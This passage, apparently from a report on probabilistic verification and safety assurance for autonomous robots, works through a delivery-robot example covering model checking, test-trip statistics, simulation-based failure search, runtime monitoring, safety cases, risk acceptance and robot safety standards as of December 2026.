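Operators have reasons to favour speed even without being told to. An operator who switches the robot from C to B saves an hour over 20 trips and has a 54% chance of seeing no collision on those trips. The operator sees the time saved every day, while the harm is rare and mostly falls on other people. A bonus for fast deliveries would make speed more tempting. Neither the palette study nor the CRED study gave participants a delivery target, so their results don't show how people use such controls under pressure.

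As a safeguard, someone responsible for safety could set the limit at 0.03, and the operator could choose between B and C. The operator could make the robot more cautious at any time but would need approval to use A. The commands in Shaikh and Goodrich's study implied a similar division, since a commander set the priorities and the participant only entered them. The person who sets the limit shouldn't have a delivery target either, or they will face the same pressure as the operator.

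Restricting the operator too tightly is also risky, because the operator may know something the planner's estimates don't include. For example, if rain has made route C slippery, the screen may still show only 2 collisions in 1,000 trips. The operator should then be able to stop deliveries without approval, even though the planner still rates C as the safest route.

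## Checking that the stated risk is true

Route C's figure of 2 expected collisions in 1,000 trips is calculated from the planner's model, so the real rate on the pavement may differ. Engineers can check the figure by analysing the model, counting collisions on real trips, searching for failures in simulation, and monitoring the robot in service.

### Verifying a fixed policy

Fixing the policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which has no choices left:

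$$P_\pi(s'\mid s)=P(s'\mid s,\pi(s)).$$

A model checker can then compute the probability that the chain meets a requirement such as "never collide". Lacerda and colleagues (2019) note that this is generally much quicker than finding a policy, because a fixed policy reaches only some of the model's states. In their example, a robot has to visit three rooms, and each door is open with probability 0.9. The robot visits all three with probability 0.729. Its expected time is 18.27 seconds if it succeeds and 14.58 if it fails.

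The 0.729 is $0.9^3$, which assumes the doors are independent. If a caretaker always locked all three together, the probability would be 0.9. If no two doors were ever shut at the same time, it would be 0.7. Each door is open 90% of the time in all three cases, so nobody could distinguish the cases using separate records for each door.

A proof that route C has a collision probability of 0.002 would also assume that the model includes every way a trip can end in a collision, that its probabilities are right, and that the robot carries out the policy as modelled. The certificates from Meng and colleagues, for example, apply to arm positions predicted by a network trained in simulation.

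Small errors in the inputs can have a large effect over a long task. In *RoboVerify* (2026), a method for recovering from robot failures cut the chance of failure per round from 5.7% to 1.7%. This raises the chance of success over 20 rounds from 31% to 71%. If an engineer put 1.7% into a model when the true figure was 5.7%, a proof based on that model would give a success rate more than twice the real one.

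If a chain is too large for an exact calculation, statistical model checking simulates it many times and estimates the probability with a margin of error. Like an exact result, this estimate describes the model, which may differ from the real robot. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also describe using model checking to assess designs against safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

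### Adding a camera's mistakes to the model

Nobody can write down a formula for when a neural network will miss a pedestrian. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, measured a network's mistakes instead. Their simulated car has to brake for a stationary obstacle, which it detects with a camera. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into bins and record how often the network detects the obstacle in each.
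2. Replace each detection rate with a confidence interval. For 95% confidence that 20 intervals are all right, each needs 99.75%.
3. Widen each interval, because the detection rate also changes within a bin. A curve fitted to the data gives the amount.
4. Use the intervals in an interval MDP and compute the lowest and highest probability of stopping in time.

The data came from 181,000 observations over 500 drives. Cleaveland and colleagues then ran 500 separate braking tests in the same simulator. The car crashed in 330 of them, which puts the true chance of stopping in time between about 0.30 and 0.38. The computed range contained this interval at every bin width they tried. When they used the measured detection rates without intervals, as earlier work had done, the result never contained the true value.

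The guarantee assumes that the widening in the third step is large enough, which Cleaveland and colleagues say was largely true in their tests. The model also assumes that detection depends only on distance, which could hide correlated mistakes. Suppose a network detects cars in 80% of frames. If its mistakes are independent, it misses a car five times in a row with probability $0.2^5=0.00032$. If it instead misses every dark car and no others, and a fifth of cars are dark, the probability is 0.2, although the average detection rate is the same.

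Running more simulations doesn't test the assumption that judgements are independent if every simulation makes it. *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) reports 254,000 simulated trials in which each judgement about an action's effects was conclusive with probability 0.962, independently of the others. The large number of trials makes the estimates precise, but it can't show what happens when one cause, such as glare, spoils several judgements at once.

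### How many trips without a collision?

Testing the real robot avoids most of these modelling assumptions. If the chance of a collision is $p$ on every trip and trips are independent, the robot completes $n$ trips without a collision with probability $(1-p)^n$. To support a rate below 0.002 with 95% confidence, that probability must be at most 0.05 when $p=0.002$:

$$0.998^n\le0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.998}\approx1496.4.$$

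The robot therefore needs 1,497 collision-free trips, or about ten days of nonstop driving on route C. For small $p$, the number of trips needed is about $3/p$.

A test that allows one collision needs about 2,370 trips, because the probabilities of zero and one collision must then add up to at most 0.05. For $k$ failures in $N$ independent trials, *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) gives the general upper limit at confidence $1-\alpha$ as

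$$u=F^{-1}_{\beta}(1-\alpha;\;k+1,\;N-k),$$

where $F^{-1}_\beta$ is the inverse of the cumulative beta distribution. One collision in 1,497 trips gives a limit of about 0.0032.

The team has to choose the number of trips before the test starts. If it plans 1,497 trips and extends the test to 2,370 only after seeing a collision, a robot with a true collision rate of 0.002 has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

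Robots that are safer than stated often fail this test too. A robot with a true collision rate of 0.001, half the stated figure, has only a 22% chance of completing 1,497 trips without a collision. Even at a rate of 0.0002, the chance is 74%. A single collision therefore doesn't show that the stated rate was wrong.

Most robot experiments are far too small to support a rate like 0.002. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* that most studies report success rates from about 20 to 40 trials. *CSymPlan* (2026) reports no safety violations in 30 trials with a physical robot arm, which is consistent with a true violation rate of up to 9.5% per trial.

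Confirming a collision rate of at most one in a million trips would take about three million collision-free trips. At 10 minutes each, that is 57 years of continuous driving for one robot, or nearly seven months for a fleet of 100.

### After an update or a move

These calculations assume that the chance of a collision stays the same, but a software update can change it. A robot that makes 3,000 trips a year and gets an update every month makes only 250 trips with each version. A month without a collision then supports only the claim that the rate is below about 0.012, which is six times the stated rate. Pooling the months would help only if the updates left the risk unchanged, and the test is meant to check whether they did.

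New conditions have a similar effect. Suppose a team tested route C only in dry weather, but it rains on a tenth of trips and rain raises the collision probability to 0.06. The overall rate is then 0.0078, nearly four times the stated figure.

It is hard to guess which changes to a robot's surroundings will affect its performance. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) found in *Predictive Red Teaming* that changing the height of a table cut a robot arm's success rate from about 65% to 10%, while a person standing close to the table made little difference.

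In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) test whether an old model still applies at a new site. They build an interval MDP from data at one site and then record runs at another. For each state, they use the new data to estimate the probability that the new error rates fall within the old intervals. The score is the median of these probabilities across states.

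In a simulated navigation task, the score was 0.65 to 0.78 when conditions hadn't changed. It was zero in all ten changed environments, where the robot's success rate fell from 100% to between 2.5% and 50.5%. These were large changes, and Peper and colleagues left out smaller ones that they couldn't label conclusively. Their formal guarantee also requires the lowest score of any state, and the median can be good even when nearly half the states have bad scores.

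Wider intervals make the old model more likely to cover the new site, but they lower the level of safety the model checker can prove.

### Simulations that search for failures

A simulator can run millions of trips, but most will be uneventful if collisions are rare. Falsification instead searches for a case that violates a requirement. To test the requirement "never collide", the software could vary when a pedestrian steps out and how fast they walk, keeping any change that reduces the robot's clearance. If the clearance falls from 40 cm to 10 cm and then below zero, the search has found a collision. If the search finds none, a collision may still be possible in cases it didn't try.

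A collision found this way might be wildly improbable. Adaptive stress testing looks for probable ones by training an opponent that controls disturbances such as sensor errors and pedestrians' movements. The opponent earns a reward for causing a collision and loses points for improbable disturbances. If $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, it tries to maximise

$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t)$$

over sequences that end in a collision. It would prefer a camera failure with a probability of one in 20,000 to a sprinting pedestrian with a probability of one in 10 million. Engineers can then fix the likelier failure first, but the search doesn't give the total probability of a collision.

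Importance sampling estimates the total probability of a collision by making dangerous events more common in simulation, then weighting each run to correct for this. Suppose a collision on route C happens only if a pedestrian steps out, with probability 0.02, and the camera independently misses them, with probability 0.1. The collision probability is then 0.002, so 1,000 ordinary runs would include only about two collisions.

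If the simulator raises both probabilities to 0.5, about 250 of the 1,000 runs end in a collision. Each of these gets the weight

$$\frac{0.02}{0.5}\times\frac{0.1}{0.5}=0.008,$$

so the estimate is $250\times0.008/1000=0.002$. The standard error is about 0.0001, compared with 0.0014 for ordinary simulation, which would need about 166 times as many runs to match it.

The precision can be misleading because the weights use the assumed probabilities. If pedestrians actually step out on 6% of trips, the true collision rate is 0.006, but the simulation will still give 0.002 no matter how many runs it has. Badithela and colleagues raise this problem for self-driving cars, where the real distribution of surroundings is hard to model.

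### Correcting a simulator with real trials

Results are often better in simulation than on the physical robot. In *Risk-Guided Diffusion* (2025), a navigation method eliminated safety violations in simulation but cut them only by a factor of almost four in a real test yard. The simulated and physical robots were different models, which may explain part of the gap.

Badithela and colleagues correct for such gaps by repeating some simulated trials on the real robot. If $f_i$ is the simulated result and $Y_i$ the real one in the same conditions, with $n$ paired trials and $N$ further simulations, the estimate is

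$$\hat\mu=\frac1{n+N}\sum_{i=1}^{n+N}f_i+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

A success rate measured in simulation can be corrected using paired trials, which are run both in simulation and on the real robot. For example, if the robot succeeds in 90% of all simulations, but in 88% of the simulated paired trials and 80% of the real ones, subtracting the 8-point difference from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 82%. In experiments with robot arms, this correction reduced the number of real trials needed for similarly tight bounds by 20% to 25%. It didn't help when the simulator was too inaccurate.

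The method works less well when harm is rare. Even if the simulation and the real robot had matching outcomes in all 100 paired trips, their collision rates could still differ by about 0.03, which is 15 times route C's stated rate.

### Predicted and observed failure rates

Few studies have checked a planner's risk figures against actual outcomes. *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty* (2026) found no systematic comparison of theoretical and observed collision rates for robots that replan as they move. It cites several studies in which collisions were much rarer than the planner's limit. This suggests that the planners overestimated risk, which can cause the freezing robot problem, where a robot stops because it judges every path too dangerous.

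Stated and observed rates may also cover different lengths of time. With a risk level of 0.01, the planner in *U-OBCA* (2026) had collisions in 2.9% of 1,000 simulated trials. Both figures could be correct, because the risk level probably applies to each step, while the 2.9% is the share of trials with a collision at any of 100 steps.

The guarantee in *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* (2026), which is about damaged robots, limits an average loss from choosing the wrong plan, not the chance of falling. Missions on which the robot uses its fallback count as zero loss. If a robot used its fallback on nine missions out of ten, an average loss of 0.01 over all missions would mean an average of 0.1 on the missions it accepted. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by separately reporting how often the planner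 finds a plan and how often those plans succeed.

*EGT* (2026) compares predicted and observed success in 650 simulated runs. In runs where the predicted chance of success averaged 6.6%, the robot succeeded 21.3% of the time. In runs where success was predicted with certainty, the robot failed 0.8% of the time. The second error is smaller but matters more for safety, since 0.8% is four times route C's collision rate.

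Two studies made such comparisons on physical robots. Majumdar and colleagues edited camera images to show changes such as different lighting, and predicted a robot arm's success rate from how unfamiliar the edited images were to its policy. In more than 500 real trials under 12 changed conditions, the predictions were off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for another.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) used a learned video model to predict the outcomes of 540 real runs by six policies. The predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.983. This is strong evidence that the model can rank policies, but a correlation can be perfect even if every prediction is 20 percentage points too high.

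Both studies measured task success, and failures are common enough to count in a few hundred trials. An average error of 0.10 is 50 times route C's collision probability of 0.002, so neither result supports a claim that precise. Lacerda and colleagues' planner ran on the STRANDS robots for up to four months at a time, but their evaluation doesn't compare predicted with observed success rates.

### Modelling people

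Human behaviour is harder to model than wheel slip, because people respond to the robot. Pedestrians who learn that the robot always stops may step in front of it more often, and data collected before it arrived wouldn't include this change in behaviour.

Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe models of people built from recorded behaviour, and a pharmacy model that uses expert estimates to calculate human error rates. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025) combines several interdependent models. In one example, a robot helps people dress, and the result depends on both the user's state and whether the robot picks up the garment. The study computes the best policy for various values of the probabilities involved. This shows how much the best policy depends on those values, but someone still has to observe real users to find out which are right.

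### Monitoring in service

Once the robot is in use, every trip provides evidence about its collision rate. Suppose the operator wants to know whether the rate on route C is 0.02 instead of 0.002. The software starts a score at 1, then multiplies it by 10 (0.02/0.002) after each collision and by about 0.982 (0.98/0.998) after each safe trip. If the true rate is 0.002 or lower, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm set at 20 would go off if there were two collisions in the first 90 trips or three in the first 217.

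If the true collision rate were 0.02 from the start, the alarm would take between about 106 and 188 trips on average to go off, or two to four collisions. It would take longer if the rate rose after many safe trips, because the score would have fallen far below 1 by then.

Monitoring the model's assumptions can give an earlier warning. With the reaction time and braking from the wall example, the robot should stop from 1.5 m/s within 0.75 seconds. A runtime monitor can check the formula

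$$\mathrm{G}(\mathit{brake}\rightarrow \mathrm{F}_{\le0.75\,\mathrm{s}}\,\mathit{stopped})$$

every time the robot brakes. (The stopping property proved for Safe-ROS had no such deadline.) A robot that brakes 50 times a day tests this assumption 50 times a day, so a wet pavement could trigger the monitor on the first trip, before anyone is hurt. The operator would then know not to rely on the 0.002.

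Learned policies have fewer explicit assumptions to check. The survey *No Free Checker* (2026) describes monitors that predict the robot's next observation and measure how far the actual one differs. Other monitors estimate whether any action can still prevent a failure. Such monitors can make many mistakes. On a sorting task in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), the proposed detector flagged 75% of failed runs but also 43% of successful ones.

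A monitor with a limited false-alarm rate can still miss real problems. *What Must a Model Tell a Planner?* describes a check with a proven limit on its false-alarm rate for robots like those in the calibration data. The limit doesn't cover how often the check would miss a robot with a new kind of damage.

### What each method can establish

| Method | Can establish | Can't establish |
|---|---|---|
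| Model checking a fixed policy | The probability of harm in the model, or bounds on it | That the model includes every hazard and has the right probabilities |
| Real trips | An upper limit on the collision rate for one version in the tested conditions | Very low rates in a practical time, or the rate after a change |
| Falsification | That a particular failure can happen in the simulator | How likely it is, or that no other failure exists |
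| Adaptive stress testing | Which of the failures it finds are most probable under the assumed disturbances | The total probability of failure |
| Importance sampling | A rare probability in the simulator | That the simulated events are as common in reality |
| Simulation with paired real trials | Average performance, corrected for the simulator's bias | Rare collision rates, without a very large number of real trials |
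| Monitoring in service | That collisions are too frequent or a measured assumption has failed | That the robot was safe before its first trip, or that unmeasured assumptions hold |

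## Safety cases, standards and accepting the risk that remains

Model checking, test trips and simulation each support only part of the claim that route C is safe. A safety case uses their results as evidence in a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Safety standards often require one, according to Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*.

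Engineers often draw the safety argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). A goal is a claim, and a strategy splits it into smaller goals until evidence can support each one directly. The drawing also records the context, the assumptions and the justification for each step.

### A safety case for route C

The top claim might be that a robot running the current software on route C in dry weather has a collision probability of at most 0.002 per trip, and that this risk is acceptable. The context would define a collision and give the robot's top speed as 1.5 m/s. The argument that the probability is this low has five parts.

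| Claim | Evidence | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The team knows the ways a trip can cause harm | Hazard analysis and incident records | Harm may take a form nobody listed, as it did for the bus passengers in Tallinn |
| The policy meets the limit in the model | Model checking | The model's probabilities may be wrong |
| The real robot meets the limit | 1,497 trips without a collision | The trips cover one software version in dry weather |
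| The robot stops from 1.5 m/s within 0.75 seconds | Brake tests and a runtime monitor | Brakes wear out |
| The robot makes only dry trips on route C | Software that blocks A and B and cancels trips in rain | Rain may start during a trip |

The safety case depends on the last row, because a robot that also ran in the rain could far exceed the limit. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that safety cases usually cover a stated environment and often rely on a human operator to keep the machine within it. A robot without an attentive operator has to recognise for itself that conditions have changed and then do something safe.

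A team that is 95% sure of each of the five claims may be only 75% sure that all five hold, so it should decide beforehand what would make it reopen the safety case. Two collisions in the first 90 trips in service would be a good reason, as would a single stop that took longer than 0.75 seconds.

### Generating the argument from a model checker

Teams mostly update safety cases by hand, so a case can become outdated when the software changes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called PRISM2GSN that rewrites part of the argument automatically. When an engineer saves the file of formal requirements, the tool runs the PRISM model checker and writes one goal for each requirement, with the formula as context and PRISM's result as evidence.

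Their example is a wheeled robot that visits four points in a nuclear store and measures radiation. It slows down above one radiation threshold and stops above a higher one. PRISM computes figures such as the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone. A second model checker confirmed that the 209-state model of the safety controller can't deadlock.

The scenario is illustrative, and Abeywickrama and colleagues have so far built only the design stage of a framework that is also meant to cover operation and updates. Engineers still link the second checker's results by hand. PRISM calculates a probability for the navigation requirements, but the requirements set no limit, so someone has to decide which values are acceptable.

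A formula can also fail to match the claim it supports. The paper describes one requirement as a guarantee that warning-level radiation always triggers caution mode. The printed formula is

$$\mathrm{P}_{\ge1}[\mathrm{F}(\mathit{warning}\wedge\mathit{caution})],$$

which requires only that the robot is in caution mode during a warning at some point. A robot that ignored nine warnings and responded to the tenth would satisfy it. The claim needs $\mathrm{G}(\mathit{warning}\rightarrow\mathrm{F}\,\mathit{caution})$ instead. PRISM2GSN would copy the weaker formula into the safety case without detecting the mismatch.

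After the second threshold, the robot's safe state is to stay where it is and wait for recovery. If a person has to fetch it, the safety case also needs a claim about that person's radiation dose.

In Yan and colleagues' method, engineers write each requirement in a restricted form of English, and templates automatically turn it into a formula for one of two model checkers or a theorem prover. This should make mismatches between requirement and formula less likely, although an engineer can still choose the wrong requirement. The case studies are a robot that unscrews parts and adapts to new types of screw, a safety monitor for an underwater vehicle, a battery-powered mail robot, and a high-voltage controller that could start a fire.

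The method starts from a partly written safety case and fills in evidence for its lowest-level claims, each of which is that a model of the software meets a requirement. If a requirement changes, an engineer must rewrite it by hand, but the rest of the update can then run automatically. For route C, the method could supply evidence for the second row of the table, but the other four rows would still need tests, records and judgement.

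### How low the risk has to be

The second half of the top claim is that a risk of 0.002 is acceptable, which no test can establish. Engineers usually begin with a hazard analysis, which lists what could go wrong and estimates how likely and how severe each result is. For the delivery robot, the list should include harm it could cause by standing still. Koopman and Widen cite 74 reports by San Francisco's fire department that robotaxis interfered with its work. None definitively led to an injury, but a stopped vehicle can delay an ambulance.

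Judging each hazard separately can hide the total risk. Ten hazards with a probability of 0.0005 each per trip may look acceptable individually, but they add up to about 0.005 per trip. According to Koopman and Widen, the road-vehicle standard ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require manufacturers to quantify the total risk, while UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

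The EU Machinery Regulation also sets an order in which manufacturers must reduce risk, in wording that the website Certifico reproduces:

1. Eliminate hazards or, if that isn't possible, minimise risks through the design itself.
2. Add protective measures against the risks that remain.
3. Tell users about the residual risks, meaning those left after all protective measures.

For the delivery robot, a lighter body and a lower top speed belong to the first step, a safety filter belongs to the second, and a screen that warns the operator about route A belongs to the third. A manufacturer that could block route A therefore shouldn't rely on the warning alone.

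British regulators generally apply the ALARP principle, which Eastwood and colleagues built into their planner. The usual test in the US and the EU is the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain this difference in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* and add that, in practice, regulators using either test ask whether the manufacturer could or should have reduced a particular risk further.

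Suppose the delivery robot makes 3,000 trips a year on route C, with six expected collisions, and a second camera would halve that number. Over five years, the camera would prevent 15 collisions. If it costs €3,000, that is €200 per collision avoided. If an average collision does €500 of harm, ALARP requires the camera. If the camera costs €150,000, that is €10,000 per collision avoided, which is 20 times the harm and probably grossly disproportionate. A collision probability of 0.002 per trip could therefore go from acceptable to unacceptable because the camera became cheaper.

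### Comparing the robot with a person

Another test is whether the robot does less harm than a person doing the same job. A German government ethics commission adopted this test for automated cars in 2017, calling it a "positive risk balance". Koopman and Widen accept it as a necessary condition, but they show how much the result depends on which human driving is used for comparison. In Pennsylvania, for example, the death rate per mile is about five times as high on the most dangerous type of road as on the safest.

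The same problem would arise with the delivery robot. If human couriers take route A and have a collision rate of 0.01, a robot with a rate of 0.002 on route C looks five times as safe. But if couriers would have a rate of 0.001 on route C, the robot is twice as dangerous as a person on the same route, and the whole improvement comes from the choice of route.

Koopman and Widen call a related effect a risk subsidy. They cite Noah Goodall's estimate that early users of a driving-automation feature had 11% more crashes with it on than with it off. The cars could still look safer than the average car because they had better safety equipment. A fair comparison would be with human drivers in cars that have the same equipment.

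People may also want self-driving cars to be much safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a study by Liu and colleagues in which people found a self-driving car tolerable if it was four to five times as safe as a human driver, but broad acceptance required it to be about 100 times as safe.

### Lower total harm and who bears it

Suppose couriers on route C have six collisions in 1,000 trips, five that injure only the courier and one that injures a pedestrian. A robot has two in the same number of trips, both with pedestrians. The robot has two thirds fewer collisions in total but twice as many with pedestrians.

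In a 2017 RAND report on automated cars, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves argued for judging by net harm, because waiting for a nearly perfect system leads to more deaths if an imperfect one is already safer than people. In this example, the robot avoids four collisions in every 1,000 trips. If a redesign to protect pedestrians took three months, or 750 trips, waiting would lead to three more collisions overall. The people hurt in those collisions matter as much as the pedestrians the delay protects.

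Koopman and Widen give three reasons why a lower total isn't enough:

- **Risk moved onto others.** The couriers accepted the risk and were paid for the work, but the pedestrians did neither. Koopman and Widen quote Goodall's example of an automated car that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.
- **Concentrated harm.** Total deaths might halve while everyone still killed is a child getting on or off a school bus. People would expect the manufacturer to fix such a pattern.
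- **Negligence.** Courts judge what happened in a particular case. A driver with a perfect 40-year record is still at fault for running a red light while drunk. Koopman and Widen argue that a manufacturer whose software drives negligently should likewise not be able to cite its average record as an excuse.

One proposal is to define safety as meeting a set of constraints, which can include a limit on total harm. A constrained planner can already work this way. The robot in the example meets a cap of 0.006 on all collisions but exceeds a cap of 0.001 on collisions with pedestrians.

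Koopman and Widen acknowledge that such constraints can increase total harm. For instance, they suggest that a car shouldn't swerve into a pedestrian who was not already in danger, even to save several passengers. The net-harm argument is strongest where no redesign could prevent the transfer of risk, and weaker where a small change, such as a lower speed near a school, would prevent it.

Net harm is also hard to measure when deployment decisions are made. Koopman and Widen put the US traffic death rate at about one per 74 million miles, so early deaths are too few to estimate net harm reliably. An engineer can check much sooner whether a vehicle stops at red lights. A forecast that assumes accidents are independent would also miss the risk that one faulty update affects every robot in a fleet at once.

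### What the rules require in December 2026

A robot's legal and technical requirements depend on where it works. ISO 10218 is the international standard for industrial robots, and its 2025 edition is the first major revision since 2011 (Control Design, *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit*, 2025). The new edition adds robot classes with matching requirements for safety functions (*A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*) and incorporates an earlier specification on robots that work alongside people (The Robot Report). It doesn't cover the delivery robot, because its scope excludes service robots in places open to the public (ISO, *Robotics*, 2025).

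Service robots come under ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* lists a new edition as a final draft in the approval phase, and Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reports that it was still unpublished in September 2026. The new edition covers personal and commercial service robots, including physical contact with people, but not industrial or medical robots.

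Legged robots need different rules because switching off the power can make them fall. A draft standard, ISO 25785-1, addresses this risk for robots that need active control to stay upright, whether they have legs or wheels. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* describes it as a committee draft and limits it to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it would not cover a humanoid in a care home. According to a guide covered by Le Fil Robotique, none of five planned ISO documents for humanoid and legged robots had been published. A projection in *What "Safe Robot" Means* by Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) has humanoid shipments rising from about 2,500 in 2024 to around 82,000 in 2026.

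On 2 December 2026, China's industry ministry announced a consultation on plans for a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoids and eight other standards, including ones on mechanical and electrical safety. The ethics standard would cover tracing responsibility and give each robot a code that nobody can alter, according to 周 and 张 (2026) in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*. These are plans to write standards and do not yet bind manufacturers.

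The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to a note to the Northern Ireland Assembly. Manufacturers must assess risks even where no harmonised standard exists yet, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), requires the European Commission to add safety requirements for certain high-risk AI systems used as safety components. The Commission has until August 2028 to do so, according to Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers*.

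The software that chooses between routes may not count as a safety component. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), limits the term to parts that fulfil a safety function, are sold separately and aren't necessary for the machine to work. A delivery robot can't work without its route-choosing software. But the EU's AI Act defines the term separately, so the software could still come under the new requirements.

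None of these rules appears to set a maximum probability of harm for a whole robot, although they do contain other numbers. For example, the specification that ISO 10218 absorbed limits how hard a robot may press on different parts of the body, but not how often it may touch someone. The rules also don't appear to require anyone to disclose the trade-off. A manufacturer has to tell users about residual risks, but it could do so for route B without mentioning that route C is safer. IEEE 7001 comes closer, since its higher levels include answers to "what if" questions, but it is voluntary.

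### Why a performance level is not a collision rate

Robot standards set numerical targets for safety functions, such as stopping when a person is in the way. ISO 13849-1 grades these functions from performance level a to e by how often they fail dangerously. Level d, which is commonly required for robots, means fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours.

Route C's collision probability of 0.002 per ten-minute trip is 0.012 per hour, or 12,000 times that limit. The two figures are compatible because a performance level covers only faults, such as a broken relay or a software error in the stop function. A collision can also happen without a fault, for example when a working camera misses a person in a dark coat.

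In the importance-sampling example, route C's collision probability was 0.002 because pedestrians stepped out on 2% of trips and the camera missed one in ten of them. The robot makes 3,000 such trips a year, which take 500 hours. At level d, the stop function has a less than 0.0005 chance of failing in that time. Even if a failure went unnoticed until the end of the year, the risk of failure would add at most about 0.000005 to the average collision probability per trip. Upgrading to level e would make almost no difference, whereas halving the camera's misses would halve the collisions.

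The planner mainly affects how often pedestrians step out in front of the robot. If pedestrians step out on 50% of trips on route A and 30% on route B, the same camera gives collision probabilities of 0.05 and 0.03. The stop function has the same performance level on all three routes, although A has 25 times as many collisions as C, so a certificate for the function can't justify the choice of route.

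### Who answers for the operator's choice

The manufacturer signs a declaration that its machine meets the EU's requirements and marks the machine to show this. A company that builds a robot for its own use also counts as a manufacturer. If the robot comes with a setting that lets the operator choose route A, the manufacturer has foreseen that choice, so its risk assessment has to cover it, and a safety case for route C alone would not be enough.

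Even occasional use of a faster route can invalidate the claim. If the operator chooses B on one trip in ten and C on the rest, the average collision probability is

$$0.9\times0.002+0.1\times0.03=0.0048,$$

more than twice the claimed limit.

However, the operator's company may take on the manufacturer's duties if it alters the software to allow something the manufacturer ruled out. This happens if the change is a "substantial modification", which can be purely digital. To qualify, the change must increase risk and also require either new guards or protective devices that involve modifying the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong. Raising a risk cap from 0.002 to 0.05 might not qualify, even though it permits 25 times as many collisions.

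Companies that use robots also have duties. A US standard published in 2026 sets out what users of industrial mobile robots must do to operate them safely, according to Automation World's *New ANSI Standard Completes Industrial Mobile Robot Safety Series* (2026). According to a background document from the Austrian Parliament, the outgoing EU directive assumed that a driver or operator was responsible for a machine's movement. That assumption is hard to apply to a robot that chooses its own path.

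The person nearest the robot can take the blame for other people's decisions, which the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". Koopman and Widen give the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the test driver wasn't paying attention and that the company had a deeply deficient safety culture. The driver received probation after a plea deal, while the company faced no criminal charge.

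An operator who selects route A because the screen shows it saves six minutes could be in a similar position. Under the division described earlier, someone responsible for safety sets the limit and the operator chooses within it. A fairer arrangement would also include the manufacturer, which would sign for the range of settings it makes available, including the riskiest. The safety manager would sign for the limit at a particular site, using evidence from that site. The operator would be responsible for ignoring a known danger, but not for the risk the other two had approved.
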